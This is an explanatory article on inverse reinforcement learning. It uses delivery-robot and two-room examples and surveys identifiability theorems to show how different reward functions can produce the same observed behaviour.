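# Inferring an agent's reward from its behaviour, and how observers mistake its motives

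## What an observer sees and what it must infer

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's reward function, a rule that scores situations or actions, from its behaviour. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour that earns a high total score. The agent can be a person, an animal, a robot or a program, and the observer can be a person or an algorithm.

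Good reward functions are hard to write by hand. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, give the example of training a language model to keep a polite tone. It is very difficult to write a scoring rule for politeness that a system can't satisfy in some unintended way. Demonstrations may be easier to get, and inverse reinforcement learning could turn them into a reward function. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a Google Maps project that inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips. Its recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%.

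Quite different motives can produce the same behaviour. Statisticians call this a problem of identifiability.

### One robot, three routes

A delivery robot can carry parcels across a building by three routes. The short route takes 4 minutes but runs past a vase, which the robot has a 10% chance of breaking. The other two routes have no risk. The window route takes 7 minutes and has a view, and the plain route takes 8 minutes and has no view.

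Now imagine two robots with different concerns. The careful robot counts a broken vase as 60 minutes lost and gets nothing from the view. The view-loving robot ignores breakage and values the view at 6 minutes. Writing lost time as a negative number gives each route a utility:

| Route | Minutes | Chance of breakage | View | Careful robot | View-loving robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 4 | 10% | no | −4 − 0.1 × 60 = −10 | −4 |
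| Window | 7 | 0 | yes | −7 | −7 + 6 = −1 |
| Plain | 8 | 0 | no | −8 | −8 |

Both robots prefer the window route. Someone at the far end of the building who sees only which route the parcels arrive by cannot tell a robot that protects vases from one that would smash them.

Even an observer who already assumes the robot is being careful learns only a lower bound on how much a breakage matters to it. Let C be the number of minutes the robot counts as lost when the vase breaks. The short route then counts as 4 + 0.1C minutes and the window route as 7, so choosing the window route implies 4 + 0.1C > 7, or C > 30. The choice is consistent with a C of 31 or 1,000 as well as the true value of 60.

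If the observer doesn't assume that the robot is careful, more motives fit its behaviour. If v is the value of the view in minutes, the window route beats the short one whenever 0.1C + v > 3, and beats the plain one whenever v > −1. The careful robot (C = 60, v = 0) satisfies both conditions, as do the view-loving one (C = 0, v = 6) and a robot with a mild concern for each (C = 20, v = 2). The observer can rule out a robot that cares about neither, since that robot would take the short route. But a whole region of values for C and v remains possible, and the behaviour itself gives the observer no reason to prefer one point in it to another.

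### The same thing in symbols

Researchers usually describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of a sequence of choices. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) writes an MDP as (S, A, τ, μ₀, R, γ). S is the set of possible states of the world, and A is the set of actions the agent can take. The transition probabilities τ give the chance of reaching each next state s′ after action a in state s, and μ₀ gives the chance of starting in each state. The reward function R(s, a, s′) assigns a number to each such step. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps away by γᵗ.

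An agent's policy π(a | s) is the probability that it takes action a in state s. The long-run value Q(s, a) is the discounted total reward expected from taking action a in state s and then following some policy. An optimal agent always takes an action with the highest Q, calculated on the assumption that it acts optimally afterwards. The robot makes a single choice and then arrives, so here Q is the utility in the table.

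The observer sees the policy π, or more realistically a log of states and actions, and usually takes the transition probabilities and the discount factor as known. It does not see the reward function R. To infer R from π, it needs an assumption about how R led to π, called the behavioural model. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) defines a behavioural model as a function from reward functions to policies. Every inference about motives uses one, including the informal inferences people make about each other every day.

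Most IRL algorithms, according to Skalse and Abate, rely on one of three behavioural models. The simplest is optimality. The second is Boltzmann rationality, which allows for mistakes but makes costly mistakes rarer than cheap ones:

π(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, a′)), where the sum runs over all available actions a′.

The parameter β measures how reliably the agent picks the better action. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows it comes closer to choosing the best action every time. With β = 1 and utilities in minutes, the agent is about 2.7 times as likely to take a route as an alternative that is one minute worse. The remaining model, causal entropy maximisation, uses a formula of the same form but computes Q for an agent that puts some value on keeping its choices random. In a one-off choice such as the robot's, it gives the same probabilities as Boltzmann rationality.

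Rawat and Rust trace two explanations of the randomness to two disciplines. In machine learning, the agent chooses its actions partly at random. In econometrics, the agent always does what is best for it, but its reward includes a private component that the observer can't see. For example, the robot may have known that the window corridor was wet that morning. If these hidden components follow a bell-like distribution called the Gumbel distribution, the econometric account yields the same kind of formula. The same record of choices could therefore come from an agent that makes mistakes or from one that knows something the observer doesn't.

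### Scarce data and true ambiguity

An observer can be unsure of an agent's motive because it has seen too little behaviour, or because several motives would produce the same behaviour and watching longer wouldn't distinguish them. Identifiability concerns only the second kind of uncertainty.

Skalse and colleagues write f(R) for the data that a reward function R gives rise to, for example the policy of an agent with that reward. Two reward functions R₁ and R₂ are indistinguishable from this data when f(R₁) = f(R₂). If no two different reward functions are indistinguishable, the reward is identifiable, meaning that an observer with unlimited data could work it out exactly. Otherwise the reward is only partially identifiable, and unlimited data narrows it to a set of candidates that all produce the same f(R). Because the definition assumes unlimited data, any remaining uncertainty can't be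 due to sample size.

Suppose the two robots are perfectly rational. Both take the window route on every trip, so an observer can't tell whether a robot is careful or loves views, however many trips it watches. A different kind of data could help, such as how the robot behaves after someone has closed the window route.

Suppose instead that the robots are Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, and that the observer knows this. It considers only the two motives in the table and starts with even odds between them. It then watches a robot, which happens to be the careful one, take the window route. By Bayes' rule it should weigh each motive by how probable that motive made the choice:

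- P(window | careful) = 1 / (1 + e⁻³ + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.705
- P(window | view-loving) = 1 / (1 + e⁻³ + e⁻⁷) ≈ 0.952
- P(careful | window) = 0.705 / (0.705 + 0.952) ≈ 0.43

The careful robot has done what a careful robot should, and the observer, reasoning correctly, now puts the probability that it is careful at only about 43%, lower than before. The short route is 3 minutes worse than the window route for both robots, so it doesn't help tell them apart. The difference comes from the plain route, which is 7 minutes worse than the window route for the view-loving robot but only a minute worse for the careful one. The careful robot therefore takes the plain route fairly often, so a trip past the window is slightly more typical of the view-loving robot. If the next trip also goes past the window, the probability that the robot is careful falls again, to about 35%.

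More data would correct this mistake. A careful robot with β = 1 takes the plain route on about 26% of its trips, while a view-loving one takes it on fewer than one in a thousand. Over a dozen trips, the careful robot has a 97% chance of taking the plain route at least once, and a single such trip is very strong evidence of carefulness. For the same reason, an agent that wanted to make its motive clear might choose that route on purpose.

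After watching enough trips, the observer could do more than choose between two types. Rawat and Rust note that under the Boltzmann-type formula, the ratio of two actions' probabilities fixes the difference between their Q values. An observer that knows β can therefore work out from how often the careful robot takes each route that the window route beats the short one by 3 minutes and the plain one by 1. Those two gaps give v = 0 and C = 60 exactly. A noisy robot's occasional mistakes thus provide information that a perfect robot's choices would not.

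This depends heavily on the set-up. The observer knew β, the times and the risk, and had to find only two unknown numbers. An unrestricted reward function is harder to infer. A policy over three routes has only two free numbers, because the probabilities must sum to one, but a reward for each route requires three. Adding ten minutes to every utility does not change the robot's behaviour, so the observer cannot detect the change however long it watches.

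### Why a wrong motive matters

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Skalse and colleagues point out that an observer usually wants the reward function in order to compute something else from it, typically a good policy. If every candidate reward function gives the same result, it doesn't matter which one the observer picks. For example, someone who only wants to predict the careful robot's behaviour in the present building can believe that the robot treats a breakage as being as bad as losing 100 minutes, instead of 60, and still make the right prediction every time.

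Then someone moves the vase back from the corridor, and the risk on the short route drops from 10% to 4%. Under the robot's real reward function, the short route now comes to 4 + 0.04 × 60 = 6.4 minutes, so the robot switches to it. The observer's reward function, which had predicted every choice correctly until this change, puts the short route at 8 minutes, so the observer still expects to see the robot at the window.

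Confusing the two types is worse. When builders close the window route, the careful robot takes the plain route (−8, against −10 for the vase route), while the view-loving robot takes the vase route (−4, against −8 for the plain route) and breaks the vase on one trip in ten. A manager who has mistaken the view-loving robot for a careful one may have years of window trips to support the belief, and may already have acted on it, for example by letting the robot carry glassware or copying the supposed reward function into new machines.

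Rawat and Rust raise the same worry about self-driving cars. A reward function inferred from city driving may mix what drivers want with how city traffic moves, so a car that follows it could do well in the city and fail on rural roads. They also show how to build a wrong reward function that fits the behaviour perfectly, by setting the reward of each action equal to the logarithm of the probability with which the agent takes it. This reproduces the behaviour of any agent that follows their formula, but each action's reward then includes the value of wherever that action led when the agent was observed. The difference from the true reward is a case of potential shaping, a change to the reward that leaves the optimal policy as it was. If actions later lead somewhere else, the inferred rewards will still include the old values.

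Rawat and Rust cite an example of the same failure in simulation, from 2018 work by Fu, Luo and Levine on a four-legged "ant". One imitation method tied what it learned to the mechanics of the original body, and its ant failed completely when the researchers disabled two legs. A method designed to separate the reward from the mechanics let the ant develop a new, crawling gait.

Accurate prediction is only weak evidence that an observer has understood an agent's motives. Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay on the Alignment Forum, imagine a person who spends 99 days on a boring task in order to achieve something important on day 100. An observer who concludes that this person simply enjoys boring tasks will predict 99% of the days correctly, and may well score higher than one who has grasped the goal but gets some details of the plan wrong. Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that in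 real life the details of how someone works would reveal the goal, so a correct understanding would also predict better. They call this reasonable but aren't fully convinced, because simple models that ignore the underlying mechanism have sometimes predicted better than models built to represent it.

### From revealed preference to inverse reinforcement learning

Economists faced a version of this problem long before computer scientists did. In 1938 Paul Samuelson set out to rid economics of utility, which many of his contemporaries thought unmeasurable, and to work only from observable choices. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) describes how his programme instead produced tools for inferring utility. Houthakker showed in 1950 that consistent choices imply the existence of a utility function that would generate them, and in 1967 Afriat showed how to construct one from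 a finite set of choices.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Samuelson's more radical idea, that a preference is nothing more than a pattern of choice, found few lasting followers among economists. One of the main objections is that choices reveal preferences only to someone who knows what the chooser believes. In an example Beck retells, Sam eats a whole spoonful of wasabi because she believes it is avocado cream. An observer who concludes that Sam likes spoonfuls of wasabi will predict her next meal badly. The robot would likewise go by the window if it cared about neither vases nor views but wrongly believed that the short corridor was locked.

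Revealed preference theory mostly dealt with single purchases. Researchers in several fields extended it to choices with long-run consequences. According to a lecture from McGill University (2024), the control theorist Rudolf Kalman asked in 1964 when a given way of steering a system is optimal for some objective, and solved the case of a single input. In econometrics, Daniel McFadden's models of noisy one-off choice date from 1973, and John Rust extended them to sequences of choices in 1987. Econometricians want to know the rewards so that they can predict responses to policies nobody has tried. Rawat and Rust give the example of a cut in Denmark's very high tax on new cars. The tax had varied too little for anyone to extrapolate from experience.

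Stuart Russell posed the problem for machine learning in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998). According to *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021), he already observed that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine the reward. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) formulated the problem in terms of Markov decision processes (MDPs). It characterises the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, and treats the size of that set, which it calls degeneracy, as a key issue in every version of the problem.

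To select a single reward function, they proposed choosing the one under which the observed policy beats its rivals by the widest margin. This is a sensible tie-breaker and makes the problem efficient to solve, but it gives no particular reason to think the chosen reward function is the agent's real one. Applied to the two robots above, it would select the view-loving robot's reward function, under which the window route wins by 3 minutes, over the careful robot's, under which it wins by 1.

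## Theorems for rational agents: which reward functions fit the same policy

An observer can't work out an agent's reward function even if it knows the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the agent's decision rule, and has watched long enough to learn the agent's entire policy. How much ambiguity remains depends on whether the agent is perfectly rational or makes Boltzmann-type mistakes, and researchers have described both cases exactly.

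A world with two rooms, A and B, illustrates most of these results. In A, the agent can take a door, which always leads to B, or a detour, which leads to B half the time and otherwise leaves the agent in A. In B, both actions keep the agent there. Each step in B gives a reward of 1, each step in A gives 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

Staying in B forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, so using the door from A is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. Trying the detour once, then using the door if it fails, is worth 0.9 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 9) = 8.55, so a rational agent uses the door.

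### Perfectly rational agents

The condition in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* is for rewards that depend only on the state, so that R is a list with one number per state. Let P_a be the table of transition probabilities when the agent takes action a everywhere, and P_π the same table when it follows its policy π. The long-run values V of the states under π satisfy V = R + γP_πV, which gives V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. The agent collects R(s) whatever it does in s, so its actions differ only in where they lead. The policy is optimal exactly when, in every state, its action leads to states at least as valuable on average as any other action would:

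(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

In the two rooms, V(B) = 10R(B) and V(A) = R(A) + 9R(B). The door always leads to B and the detour leads to A or B with equal odds, so the door is optimal when V(B) ≥ V(A). That simplifies to R(B) ≥ R(A), and any pair of rewards that satisfies this inequality makes the door optimal.

A reward of zero everywhere always satisfies the condition, because the left-hand side is then zero for any policy. Every behaviour earns the same reward, so the observed behaviour is as good as any other. The observer could require the agent's action to be strictly better than the alternatives, which rules out zero, but a reward of one millionth for being in B would still meet that requirement.

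Even more reward functions fit the same policy when rewards can depend on the action. Cao and colleagues mention rewards that give the agent a positive amount for whatever it does and zero for anything else. If that amount is the same in every state, any policy can be made optimal this way, but the reward explains the agent's behaviour only by saying that it likes doing what it does.

Skalse and colleagues show how to construct every reward function that has a given set of optimal actions. Any numbers Ψ(s) can serve as the values of the states. Each optimal action then gets the average reward that makes those values correct, Ψ(s) − γE[Ψ(s′)], and every other action gets less than this formula gives for it. An observer who knows a perfectly rational agent's policy can therefore tell which actions are best in each state, but not how much better they are.

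### Agents that make mistakes

A Boltzmann-type agent reveals more about its reward through its mistakes, as the noisy delivery robot did, but Cao and colleagues count one number per state that remains unknown. A reward for every action in every state consists of |S||A| numbers, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. A policy has one fewer free number per state, or |S|(|A| − 1) in total, which leaves a difference of |S|. In the two rooms, there are four rewards to find and two free numbers in the policy.

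The algebra is simplest for the agent that maximises causal entropy, which values keeping its choices random as well as earning reward. Its policy satisfies

π(a | s) = exp(β(Q(s, a) − V(s))),

where V(s) = (1/β) log Σ exp(βQ(s, a)) is the value of being in state s. Taking logarithms gives Q(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + V(s). By definition, Q(s, a) is also the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, R(s, a) + γE[V(s′)]. Setting the two equal gives

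R(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)].

The observer knows the first term on the right from the policy, but not V. The |S| missing numbers are the values V assigns to the states. Cao and colleagues prove that the observer can't determine V from the policy, because for any choice of V, the formula produces a reward function under which the agent behaves exactly as observed.

If one candidate reward R₁ comes from values V₁ and another, R₂, from V₂, subtracting the two formulas gives

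R₂(s, a) = R₁(s, a) + γE[h(s′)] − h(s), with h = V₁ − V₂.

This is potential shaping, and it accounts for every reward that fits the policy. It doesn't affect the agent's choices because the added rewards cancel along any path. The agent gains γh(s₁) on entering state s₁ and loses the same discounted amount on leaving it. Only −h(s₀) remains, and the agent can't influence the starting state s₀. Skalse and colleagues show that the reward of a Boltzmann-rational agent, which places no value on randomness, is equally ambiguous.

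Setting V to zero everywhere leaves R(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s), the log-probability reward that *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) takes as the starting point of its method. It is easy to check that it fits. Under this reward, Σ exp(βR(s, a)) is just the sum of the probabilities, which is one, and the logarithm of one is zero. Every state then has a value of zero, the future makes no difference, and the agent picks each action with the probability it had before. (For a Boltzmann-rational agent, the observer first has to divide each probability by that of the most likely action in the same state.)

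An observer who reports this reward has only restated the policy. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves that a standard form of IRL, when it searches over log-probability rewards, is equivalent to behavioural cloning, which fits a policy to the data and ignores motives. The equivalence holds even on a finite sample. If IRL learns more about motives than imitation would, the extra information must come from restrictions on which rewards the observer considers.

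### Blocking the door

In the two rooms, take h(A) = 0 and h(B) = 10. Shaping the true reward with this h gives:

| | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Door from A | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 |
| Detour from A | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 |
| Staying in B | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0 |

Under the shaped reward, B is worth nothing, the door is worth 9, and the detour is worth 4.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 9 = 8.55. The values of the door and the detour are the same as before, so a rational agent uses the door under either reward, and a Boltzmann-rational agent takes the detour as often under one reward as under the other. But an agent with the original reward wants to be in B, while an agent with the shaped reward enjoys the journey and gets nothing from arriving.

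Then someone blocks the door, so pushing it leaves the agent in A. Under the true reward, pushing achieves nothing, and the agent should repeat the detour until it works. The value of this policy, x, satisfies x = 0.9 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5x), so x = 4.5/0.55, or about 8.2. Under the shaped reward, each push still earns 9, so pushing forever is worth 9/(1 − 0.9) = 90. Trying the detour first, and going back to pushing if it fails, is worth only 4.5 + 0.45 × 90 = 45. An agent that maximises the shaped reward will therefore keep pushing the blocked door forever.

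The log-probability reward fails in the same way. For a Boltzmann-rational agent, it is the true reward shaped by the agent's value function, with h(A) = 9 and h(B) = 10. That gives 0 for the door, −0.45 for the detour and 0 for staying in B. Once the door is blocked, pushing it still gives 0 and the detour gives −0.45, so the agent pushes the door.

Cao and colleagues recall a 1999 theorem by Ng and others that shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment, provided the added reward is γh(s′) − h(s), where s′ is the state the agent actually reaches, with no averaging over possible next states. Under that version, the agent gets 9 for reaching B and nothing for staying in A, so pushing the blocked door gets it nothing and the detour is best again. The table instead attaches the average added reward to the action, and that average is out of date once the door no longer opens.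 The observer has no evidence for choosing between the two versions, because a push never left the agent in A before the door was blocked.

### Harmless for one use, harmful for another

Skalse and colleagues turn their point about harmless ambiguity into a general test. Let f(R) again be the data that a reward R produces, and let g(R) be what the observer wants to compute from R. The ambiguity is harmless if g(R₁) = g(R₂) whenever f(R₁) = f(R₂). In the two-room example, let f(R) be the agent's policy. The example passes the test if g(R) is the best policy while the door is open, but fails if g(R) is the best policy after someone has blocked the door, even though the data and the candidate rewards are the same.

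Many uses of an inferred reward don't depend on which of the fitting rewards is the true one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves that if the transition probabilities and γ stay fixed, every reward that fits an entropy-maximising agent gives the same difference in value between any two policies. Shaping lowers the value of both policies by h(s), which cancels when they are compared. Someone who only wants to rank policies for the present building can therefore use the log-probability reward without knowing the true one.

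Moving an inferred reward to another environment is a much worse problem than the blocked door suggests. If the reward can depend on the outcome of an action, observers can infer only its average over outcomes from the policy. The detour might give a reward of 0 whatever happens, or it might give 100 for reaching B and −100 for failing. If the detour is equally likely to succeed or fail, both rewards average 0 and the agent behaves the same way. If the chance of success rises to 60%, the first reward still averages 0 but the second averages 20. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any choice of averages at the states and actions whose transition probabilities differ between the old and new environments, some reward fits the old data perfectly and has those averages in the new one. This includes cases where a simulator differs only slightly from the real world, if it differs in enough places.

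Other kinds of data narrow the candidates further. Instead of watching the agent, an observer might ask someone to compare pairs of behaviours. Skalse and colleagues work out what each source leaves open in a fixed environment, given unlimited data:

| Data | What remains open |
|---|---|
| Which actions are optimal | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| A Boltzmann-rational policy | Potential shaping, and changes to single outcomes that keep each action's average |
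| Noisy comparisons of whole histories from the start | Shaping with the same h in every starting state, and the rewards of steps the agent can never reach |
| Noisy comparisons of any two stretches of behaviour | Only the rewards of impossible steps |

This works only if the comparisons are noisy, because a judge who always picks the better behaviour reveals only the order of the behaviours. When the judge's errors follow the Boltzmann formula, their frequency also reveals how large the differences are. The strong result in the last row therefore depends on real people making mistakes according to exactly that formula, and on asking about every pair many times. It also doesn't resolve the blocked door example. While the door works, the agent can't push it and remain in A, so the comparisons put no limit on the reward for that step.

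The observer could assume that the agent cares only about which room it is in. In the two-room example, this is enough to determine the difference in reward between the rooms. If the agent is Boltzmann-rational with known β, the observer can work out from its policy that taking the door is worth 0.45 more than taking the detour. With a state-only reward, this gap equals 0.45 × (R(B) − R(A)), so the reward in B must be 1 higher than in A. This rules out the shaped reward, which differs between two actions in the same room. But the assumption also excludes the possibility that the agent enjoys going through doors. If it does, no amount of data will correct the observer's mistake.

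### Watching the agent somewhere else

The more direct remedy is to change the environment and see what the agent does. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) study an observer who chooses the environments for a perfectly rational agent whose reward depends only on the state. They separate two sources of ambiguity. The first is representational, because multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding the same number to each, does not change the agent's behaviour in any environment. No experiment can remove this ambiguity, and they argue that none needs to. A reward of zero also fits every experiment, so they exclude agents that want nothing. The second is experimental, and arises when the observer has not yet tried an environment in which two motives would lead to different behaviour.

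Amin and Singh show that an observer that can set the transition probabilities freely can remove all of the experimental ambiguity, to any chosen precision. The observer first finds the best state with a knockout tournament. It pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay in each state or move to that state's partner. The agent's choice shows which of the two it prefers, and a single environment can test all the pairs at once. The observer repeats this with the winners to find the best state, and uses a similar procedure to find the worst. For each remaining state, it then offers a choice between staying there and a gamble that ends in either the best or the worst state. It adjusts the odds until the agent is about to switch, which shows where the state lies between the two extremes.

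Each round halves what is left to learn, so the number of environments grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε the permitted error on a scale from 0 to 1. For 100 states and an error of 0.01, about twenty environments are enough. But the experimenter needs near-total control over the agent's world, which Amin and Singh themselves call unrealistic. For example, nobody can make a mouse that steps left appear in any corner of the maze with any chosen probability.

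They therefore consider an observer restricted to a fixed menu of environments, such as mazes with different walls. A simple method that always picks the environment expected to rule out the most reward functions needs only a logarithmic factor more experiments than the best possible method. In their simulations, an agent moved around a 10 × 10 grid with one square worth 10, five squares worth 1 and the rest worth nothing. When the observer used a single maze, the inferred reward of at least one square was off by more than 5, even with the best combination of maze and settings they tried. An agent heading for the square worth 10 may take a shortest path through a square worth 1, and the observer can't tell that the agent values the smaller reward until walls make the larger one far enough away.

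For noisy agents, two environments can be enough. Cao and colleagues require that they be "value-distinguishing". Let γ and T be the discount factor and transition probabilities in one environment, and γ̃ and T̃ those in the other. The condition is that

w(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a)w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ T̃(s′ | s, a)w̃(s′) for all s and a

holds only if at least one of the functions w and w̃ is constant. Each side is a shaping term, up to sign. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) puts the idea more simply: if one can shape the reward in each environment so that the results match, then identification is impossible. When the condition holds and the reward is the same in both environments, the two policies determine it up to an added constant. The observer must also know β, which fixes the scale that stays open with a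 perfectly rational agent.

Blocking the door satisfies the condition. Nothing has changed in B, so w(B) = w̃(B). The detour works as before, so w(A) = w̃(A). The door used to lead to B and now leads back to A, so the two sides can match there only if w(A) = w(B), which makes w constant. An observer who sees a noisy agent act both before and after the door is blocked can therefore recover the true rewards.

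Lowering the detour's chance of success from 50% to 49% would also be enough in theory. In practice, the observer has to estimate policies from finite samples, and with so small a change, errors in the estimates grow roughly a hundred times as much as when the door is blocked. Cao and colleagues' theorem comes down to solving a system of linear equations, and they warn that small errors in the data become large errors in the reward if the environments are nearly alike. The observer needs two environments that differ in ways that matter to the agent, and these are harder to find than two that merely differ, because the observer doesn't yet know what matters to the agent.

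### Several experts, different patience and deadlines

An observer can also get the second environment by watching a second agent. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies two experts who pursue the same reward under different transition probabilities and discount factors. Because the observer doesn't have to intervene, this approach suits existing data, such as records of drivers in two cities. But the observer has to know that the experts want the same thing. Cao and colleagues' theorem can help reveal a mistake here. It shows that a common reward either is unique up to a constant or does not exist, and if no reward fits both policies, the observer knows that one of its assumptions is wrong.

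Observing two agents who differ in patience is sometimes enough to rule out a shaped reward. Suppose two Boltzmann-rational agents with β = 1 are in the original two rooms, one with γ = 0.9 and the other with γ = 0.5. Under the true reward, the impatient agent values the door at 1 and the detour at 0.75, so it takes the detour about 44% of the time. The shaped reward fitted the patient agent perfectly. For the impatient agent, it gives values of 9 for the door and 6.75 for the detour, and so predicts the detour only about 10% of the time. The observer can therefore reject it. Shaping moves reward between the present and the future at a rate set by γ, and the two agents need different rates. To use this method, the observer must know both discount factors, but people's patience is nearly as hard to observe as their motives.

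A deadline has a similar effect on a single agent. Suppose the agent has to stop after a fixed number of steps and nothing afterwards counts. On the last step, only the immediate reward affects its choice. Under the true reward, the door and the detour both give 0, so a Boltzmann-type agent in A picks each half the time. Under the shaped reward they give 9 and 4.5, and at β = 1 the agent would choose the door about 99% of the time. The way the policy changes as the deadline approaches therefore lets an observer distinguish immediate rewards from future ones.

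Cao and colleagues prove that this identifies the reward up to a constant if the reward does not change over time and the observer knows what the final state is worth. The agent must also be able to reach every state in the same number of steps and have enough control over how long it spends in each. The observer needs records of many separate episodes, since each contains only one last step.

### Knowing what one action is worth

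Econometricians often can't change the environment, so they instead assume that the reward of one anchor action, usually doing nothing, is known in every state. John Rust's 1987 model of when to replace an engine sets one such reward to zero. Magnac and Thesmar (2002) gave the classical identification theorem, and Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, develops it for readers from both econometrics and machine learning. Kang first proves that the econometric agent, with its Gumbel-distributed private rewards, and the entropy-maximising agent of machine learning have the same Q values and policy, and produce the same distribution of records. Results about what behaviour reveals therefore apply in both fields.

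An anchor works because it supplies one number per state, which is exactly what was missing. Call the anchor action a° and its known reward g(s). Putting these into the formula for R and rearranging gives

V(s) = g(s) − (1/β) log π(a° | s) + γE[V(s′) | s, a°].

This gives one linear equation and one unknown value per state, and the system has a single solution because γ is less than 1. Once V is known, the same formula gives the reward of every other action.

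A unique answer can still be wrong. Suppose an observer of the two rooms uses the detour as the anchor and sets the detour's reward to zero in both rooms. That is correct in A, but in B every action actually has a reward of 1. The only shaped reward that fits this assumption has h(B) = 10 and h(A) ≈ 8.2. It gives about 0.8 for using the door from A and 0 for everything else. The observer concludes that the agent likes going through the door and doesn't care about being in B. When someone blocks the door, this reward also leads to endless pushing. Setting the anchor to zero is a harmless choice of units as long as the environment stays the same, but predictions about a changed environment depend on it.

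The observer must estimate how often the agent takes the anchor action, which is difficult in practice when the anchor is doing nothing and the agent hardly ever does that. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* removes the need for a single anchor. The observer needs to know only a weighted average of the rewards in each state, Σ μ(a | s)R(s, a) = g(s), for some chosen weights μ. In medicine, records of how patients fared under standard care could supply this average. The method first estimates the policy, which is a classification problem, and then uses regression to solve a linear equation for the values.

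In an experiment with 20 actions, the method combined records of behaviour with a separate sample of outcomes, and recovered the reward more accurately than anchor methods that had only the behaviour. Because the method had this extra data, the result supports measuring outcomes as much as it supports the method. In theory, too, inferring the reward from an agent's choices alone requires knowledge about rewards from another source.

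### Preferring simple motives

When no action has a known reward, the observer can choose the simplest reward function that fits the policy. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) considers agents whose rewards may change over time. This makes the ambiguity much worse, because every state has an unknown reward at every step, and the observer can explain any change in behaviour as a change in reward. The paper looks for the reward function that fits the policy with the fewest changes over time.

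Their algorithm starts at the end of the record and works backwards, extending the current period for as long as one constant reward can explain the behaviour in it. When no single reward fits, it begins a new period. They prove that this finds the smallest possible number of reward changes in time polynomial in the size of the problem. They also look for rewards built from as few features as possible, a harder optimisation problem that they solve approximately.

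They report that in several grid worlds the rewards they recovered transferred better than those from existing methods. Choosing the reward that needs the fewest changes is reasonable when motives are stable, but the proof covers only the number of changes, not the agent's actual motives. When several rewards need the same small number of changes, the algorithm picks any one of them. An agent whose motives shift often will look steadier than it is whenever a steadier explanation fits its behaviour.

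Shehab and colleagues illustrate the ambiguity with an agent that moves from A to B, either because it likes B or because it dislikes A. If A and B are the only places, the two motives are equivalent, since adding a constant to one reward function gives the other. If there is a third place, C, an agent that likes B will leave C for B, while one that merely dislikes A has no reason to leave C. An observer who chose the simpler description of the agent's feelings about A and B would have no basis for predicting what it does in C.

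### Agents that respond to one another

In a game, each player's environment includes the other players, so when one player changes strategy, the environment changes for the rest. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, study games in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower responds to it. In their main example, a team of rangers wants to learn a poacher's reward in order to plan better patrols.

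Two poachers with different rewards can behave identically when rangers patrol the north of a park on half of all days, at random. One poacher gains 6 in the north when there is no patrol and loses 2 when there is one. The other has an arrangement with the guards and gains 2 in the north regardless. Both get 0 in the south. Against this patrol, both average 2 in the north, so the rangers could not tell them apart however long they watched. If the rangers start patrolling the north every day, the first poacher will mostly move south and the second will carry on as before.

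Bergerault and colleagues require the rangers to find only a reward that leads to good patrols, even if it isn't the exact one. They prove that even this can be impossible. In some games, whichever single policy the leader sticks to, no amount of data on the follower's responses lets a learning method guarantee, with a probability above one half, that the leader's eventual loss will fall below a certain fixed amount.

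If the leader varies its policy to draw out informative responses, the loss does shrink. Their algorithm chooses such policies as it goes, and its loss after K rounds falls in proportion to 1/√K, apart from logarithmic factors, so four times as many rounds roughly halve it. They also prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate in the worst case. The result assumes that the follower's reward is a weighted sum of features the leader already knows, and that the follower responds to each policy without considering how its response will affect later ones. A poacher who realised that the rangers were running an experiment might deliberately stay away from the north for a few weeks, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

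## Theorems for agents whose rationality is unknown

The theorems so far assume that the observer knows how the agent turns a reward function into behaviour. Observers of real people don't know this, so they have to infer both a person's competence and motives from the same behaviour, which makes the ambiguity much worse.

Suppose a chess player captures an unprotected knight, which lets her opponent checkmate her. She may be a poor player who wants to win but looks only one move ahead, so she sees the free knight and misses the checkmate. Or she may be a strong player who sees the checkmate coming and wants to lose, perhaps because her opponent is her young daughter.

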